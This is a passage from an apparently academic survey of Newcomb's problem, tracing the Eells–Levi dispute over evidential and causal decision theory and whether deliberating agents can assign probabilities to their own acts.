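Eells could try to allow for this by separating decisions from acts. Suppose an agent's beliefs and desires make them certain to decide on two boxes, but there is a 0.1% chance that their hand slips and they take one. A predictor that foresees the decision but not the slip is right 99.9% of the time. The opaque box is empty whether or not the agent slips, so the act is no evidence of what the box contains, and the evidential rule favours taking two boxes. This argument works for a very accurate predictor, but not for one that also foresees slips.

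Levi would not accept the repair. In his later work, an act counts as an option only if the agent fully believes that choosing it will bring it about. Someone who thinks they might slip doesn't have that belief. If the agent rules out slips and also knows that they will decide on two boxes, one-boxing is no longer a serious possibility for them and so, on Levi's view, no longer an option.

Intuitions about the infallible case also differ from those about the ordinary one. Leslie (1991) notes that, with an infallible predictor, someone who takes only the opaque box would know they had the million and could carry it to the bank without looking inside. He adds that many people would switch to two boxes given the slightest chance of a wrong forecast, while others would still take one box if the predictor erred 15% of the time.

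Neal doubts that evidential and causal decision theory conflict when prediction is nearly perfect. Neal thinks a predictor could be that accurate only by simulating each participant's thoughts. If consciousness depends only on how a mind functions, the simulated participant is conscious too, and nobody facing the boxes can tell whether they are the original or the simulation. A choice made in the simulation affects what goes into the box, so Neal concludes that causal decision theory also recommends taking one box. If Neal is right, the case is a counterexample to Eells's claim that evidential decision theory always recommends taking both boxes, but not to his broader claim that the two theories agree.

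### Eells's reply and "Epicycles"

By 1985 Eells was attaching a condition to his claim. Sobel quotes him as holding that the evidential rule gives correct prescriptions if decision makers appropriately monitor their deliberation, for instance by knowing their own beliefs and desires. The condition doesn't help with an infallible predictor, because the agents' choices are still evidence of what was predicted, however closely they monitor themselves.

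Levi titled his final reply *Epicycles*. Epicycles were small circles that ancient astronomers added to the planets' orbits to make their theory fit what they saw, and the word now suggests a theory that survives only through added complications. The title at least hints that Levi saw Eells's defence this way. Since 1982 Eells had added metatickles, an urgency to act, and agents who learn from their own calculations.

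Metatickles make Eells's defence depend more heavily on act probabilities than it did in 1982, because at each step the agent has to use their current probability of choosing each option.

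## Can a person who is deciding assign probabilities to their own acts?

Levi came to think that people who are still choosing should not assign probabilities to their own acts, and philosophers have argued about this ever since. If he is right, his view would do the most damage to Eells's position, but it would also affect causal decision theorists, who use these probabilities too.

### Where act probabilities come in

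The causal formula needs the plain probability that the million is in the box. An agent who knows how accurate the predictor is can work this out from their own likely choice:

P(S1) = P(S1 | A1) × P(A1) + P(S1 | A2) × P(A2)

Let the predictor be right 90% of the time about each act, and let p be the agent's probability of one-boxing. Then P(S1) is 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p), or 0.1 + 0.8p, and the two acts are worth:

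U(A1) = $100,000 + $800,000 × p

U(A2) = $101,000 + $800,000 × p

An agent who is sure they will take both boxes values one-boxing at $100,000 and two-boxing at $101,000. An agent who is sure they will take one box values them at $900,000 and $901,000. So p changes the value of each act, but two-boxing is always worth $1,000 more.

In other problems p affects the advice. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, discusses Andy Egan's example Murder Lesion. The agent has a gun aimed at a king. Killing him is worth 10, missing −10 and not shooting 0. A brain lesion makes people more willing to shoot but also makes them miss. The agent is 75% likely to have it if they shoot and 12.5% likely if they don't. If s is the probability of shooting, the causal value of shooting is 7.5 − 12.5s. Shooting therefore looks good to an agent who expects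 not to shoot, and bad to one who is more than 60% sure they will. Joyce thinks the agent shouldn't act on either verdict until they have taken this information into account and their probabilities have settled.

The evidential rule involves P(A) only because the usual definition of P(S | A) divides by it. But one can also take conditional probabilities as basic, so that the agent has a degree of belief in S on the supposition that they do A. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, point out that Frank Ramsey, who founded the modern theory of subjective probability, thought this was evidently possible without a definite degree of belief in the act. Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, recommended Peter Fishburn's theory of this kind, which gives each act a probability distribution over consequences but assigns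 no probabilities to the acts themselves. The evidential rule still favors taking one box when the 0.9 and 0.1 are treated as basic.

Suppose an agent who does this also thinks that 90% of people do what the predictor forecast, whichever forecast it made. Then P(S1) = 0.1 + 0.8p and p = 0.1 + 0.8 × P(S1), and the only solution is p = 0.5. Rabinowicz shows in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002) that conditional probabilities in both directions generally fix the probability of an act in this way.

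Spohn similarly concluded that if the million is more likely given one act than given the other, anyone who has an unconditional probability for the million also has one for the act, since p = (P(S1) − 0.1) / 0.8. For example, a chooser who thinks the million is 50% likely to be there must also think they are 50% likely to one-box. An agent without act probabilities therefore can't assign a probability to the million, but they can still use the dominance argument.

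### The case against act probabilities

In 2007 Levi divided the thesis that deliberation crowds out prediction into a weaker and a stronger claim. The weaker claim is that an agent choosing among several options must regard each as a serious possibility, meaning that it is consistent with everything the agent is certain of. The stronger is that the agent should not assign a probability to any particular option, although they can be certain that they will choose one. Both claims concern only the choice at hand, and Levi lets people assign probabilities to their own later choices and to what others will do.

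Spohn's main argument is that agents don't need probabilities for their own acts in order to choose. They need to know what each act would probably lead to and how much they would like the results. They then pick the act they like best, however likely they were to pick it. People do say things like "I'm very unlikely to wear shorts outdoors next winter", but Spohn takes this as a prediction about circumstances. The speaker doubts that they will face a choice in which wearing shorts would be best, because they expect cold weather and no offer of 1,000 marks to do it.

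He also argued from betting. A common way to measure how strongly someone believes something is to find the highest price they would pay for a bet on it. A person who will pay up to $70 for a bet that returns $100 if it rains has a degree of belief of 0.7 in rain. Suppose the agent is choosing between act A, worth $10 to them, and act B, worth $12. If offered a bet on A, they can take it and then do A, which is better than doing B whenever the bet's net gain is more than $2. They should therefore pay $97 for a bet that returns $100, but refuse to pay $2 for a bet that returns $3. The $97 bet has much worse odds, and someone betting on the weather who accepted those odds would also accept the better ones. The agent's willingness to bet on A depends on the size of the gain, so it doesn't measure how likely they think A is.

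In Levi's argument, the same agent is offered a bet that returns $100 if they do B, the act they prefer anyway. They would pay up to $100 for it, since they can take the bet, do B and lose nothing. If that price measures belief, they are certain they will do B. Then A is no longer a serious possibility for them, and by Levi's weaker claim it isn't an option either. The same reasoning applies to every choice, so a rational agent would never have any options except the best ones, and the rules of rational choice would never rule anything out. Levi thought the way to avoid this was to bar deliberating agents from assigning probabilities to their options.

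The argument depends on treating the price of a bet as a measure of belief, and Levi admitted that he had not said so explicitly in his earlier presentations. Without that assumption, he thought only that act probabilities were useless in deliberation, not that they were incoherent.

### Do bets measure belief?

Rabinowicz replied that the agent in Spohn's example must be sure they will do A after paying the $97, since otherwise they could lose it. To be sure of that, they must be sure they will choose rationally. But an agent who is sure of this and can work out which act is rational is also sure what they will do, and even the weaker claim rules that out.

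He considered a version in which the agent only thinks they would probably follow through. The offer of a bet then makes A more likely, so the bet can't measure how likely A was before. But bets on next week's choices have the same effect, and Levi wants to allow predictions of those. If the agent forgot such a bet immediately, it couldn't influence the later choice. Someone who is choosing now has no time to forget, and a defender of Levi could use that difference to explain why only present choices are special.

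Rabinowicz objected to Levi's argument by comparing the agent to a motorist stuck behind a slow vehicle. The motorist is willing to change lanes and accelerate, but if they aren't sure they will change lanes, they shouldn't be willing to accelerate. Similarly, an agent might be willing to bet on B and do B, but not to pay $100 for the bet if they have any doubt about doing B. Levi answered that such doubt can't arise, because in his example betting on B and doing B is a single option under the agent's control. If the bet is separate from the choice, the person considering it isn't deliberating about B, and Levi doesn't object to their predicting what they will do.

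Levi's answer describes his example fairly, but it gives a good reason to think that the price doesn't measure belief. The agent pays $100 because they can make sure of winning. Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), rejects the measure for this sort of reason. He is confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if a bet paid him a million dollars for falling asleep, he would probably lie awake worrying about it. Eriksson and Rabinowicz (2013), in *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief*, point out more generally that bets can affect the thing the person is betting on, so a degree of belief is not the same as a betting rate. The betting arguments show that bets can't reveal act probabilities, but an agent could still have them.

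The remaining argument is that act probabilities are useless. It works against theories in which nothing depends on them, but Eells's metatickles do depend on them, and Hájek makes a similar reply on behalf of Skyrms's model of deliberation. To use this argument against Eells, Levi would first have to show that agents shouldn't treat their leanings as evidence. Hájek also cites Edward Elliott's observation that people have preferences about events they can't affect, although those preferences play no part in their decisions. Act probabilities could likewise exist even if they were useless for choosing.

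### Being certain and still having a choice

Hájek has further objections to Levi's conclusion about free choice. Rational people shouldn't be certain that they will choose rationally, because they have evidence that they sometimes don't. Even someone who was certain of it might not yet know which option was best, and could deliberate to find out. An agent who saw the answer at once would have nothing to deliberate about. This matters for Eells because his agents learn from their own calculations, and so don't know at the start which act will come out best.

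Hájek also thinks a person can be sure they won't do something they are able to do, such as order a shot of petrol with dinner. Levi could reply that ordering petrol is not an option in his sense, but then his argument depends on a definition of "option" that his opponents have no reason to accept.

Hieronymi's draft paper *Prediction and Decision* (2026) gives a more serious example, of someone wondering whether to adopt a child. A close friend is certain that they will, and they trust the friend's judgement, so they are certain too. They still haven't decided, because they don't yet see the reasons in the way the friend expects them to. Hieronymi argues that they can go on to decide without giving up the prediction. The outcome is certain, but it still depends on their decision, unlike their eventual death, which will come whatever they decide. She agrees with Levi that predicting and deciding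 are different, since we use evidence to answer whether we will act and reasons for acting to answer whether to act. But she denies that a person has to stop doing one to do the other. If she is right, even Levi's weaker claim is false.

The stronger claim also has an odd consequence. Before dinner, a person might think there is an even chance they will order red wine. According to Levi, they should drop this estimate when they start to deliberate, although they have learned nothing that counts against it. Hájek points out that Bayesians normally let people change their probabilities only in response to evidence. Rabinowicz suggests a milder reading, in which the person keeps the estimate but can't use it while choosing.

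Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction*, accepts most of Hájek's criticisms but thinks he overlooks why the thesis is attractive. She borrows Berislav Marušić's example of a would-be marathon runner who has kept only 30% of their past exercise resolutions. If the runner simply believes this evidence, it is hard to see how they can sincerely resolve to run, but ignoring it would be irrational. A second runner always keeps resolutions but has a 30% chance of getting a place through a lottery. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both, but Vavova thinks the first runner would be mistaken to see their chances as the lottery entrant does, because it is up to them whether they train.

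Vavova concludes that deliberation complicates prediction but doesn't rule it out. The runner should use the 30% figure to plan for difficulty, for instance by finding people to train with, but shouldn't treat failure as something that merely happens to them. She leaves open how to put this view into a formal theory, and says it applies to the extent that an act is hard to carry out. Taking one box or two is easy, so her argument gives Levi little support in Newcomb's problem.

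### Is the disagreement about words?

Joyce (2002), in *Levi on causal decision theory*, denies that causal decision theory requires agents to predict their own acts, but he thinks they need beliefs about their own decisions to see themselves as free. These beliefs are self-fulfilling, because becoming certain that one has decided to do A is part of deciding to do it. An agent can therefore become more confident of doing A because A looks better, and this growing confidence is evidence that they will do it. Joyce agrees with Levi that nobody should reason "I'm likely to do this, so I should". He thinks act probabilities help explain how people come to act but do not help justify what they do.

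Liu and Price think that Joyce and Levi differ mainly in terminology. Joyce counts an intention as partly a belief about what one will do, so for him forming an intention includes making a prediction. Levi uses "prediction" for a belief based on ordinary evidence. Joyce and Levi both accept that a deliberating agent may set aside evidence about what they are likely to do. Liu and Price explain this by comparing it with belief. A person who wants to know whether they believe it is raining normally looks at the weather rather than examining their own mind. Similarly, a person who wants to know what they are about to do normally considers what would be best to do.

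This difference in vocabulary explains much of the dispute over the slogan, but it doesn't explain why Joyce and Levi draw opposite conclusions about Newcomb's problem. Joyce (2007) argues in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* that Newcomb problems are real counterexamples to evidential decision theory, because agents are free to believe what they want about their present acts. Levi concludes that Newcomb problems are not proper decision problems and that evidential and causal decision theory don't conflict in them.

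### What this means for Eells and Levi

If Levi is right, Eells's derivation of the independence of act and forecast fails, and he loses metatickles as well. But it doesn't follow that Newcomb's problem goes away. Levi dismisses the problem because the story describes how likely people are to act as forecast, and deriving the probability of a forecast given an act from this also requires a probability for each forecast. Together, these probabilities imply probabilities for the acts, which Levi forbids. An agent who takes the probability of each forecast given each act as basic doesn't need act probabilities. The kind of expected utility that Levi accepts then favours one box, and Eells no longer has his argument for taking two.

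If Hájek and Rabinowicz are right, Levi's most general objection to Eells fails, but his complaints about what "reliable" means and about infallible predictors are unaffected. Eells's agents may then assign probabilities to their own acts, but Eells still has to answer Skyrms about where their deliberation ends.

Liu and Price mention a possibility that would help Eells even if Levi's thesis is true. Someone who deliberates in stages can form a tentative intention, notice it, and assign a probability to the act before starting the next stage. Ramsey's theory allows this because the person isn't choosing while making the prediction. Eells's agents could observe their own leanings in the same way between rounds of deliberation. In the last round they would need only the probabilities of the forecasts given each act, and Levi doesn't object to those.
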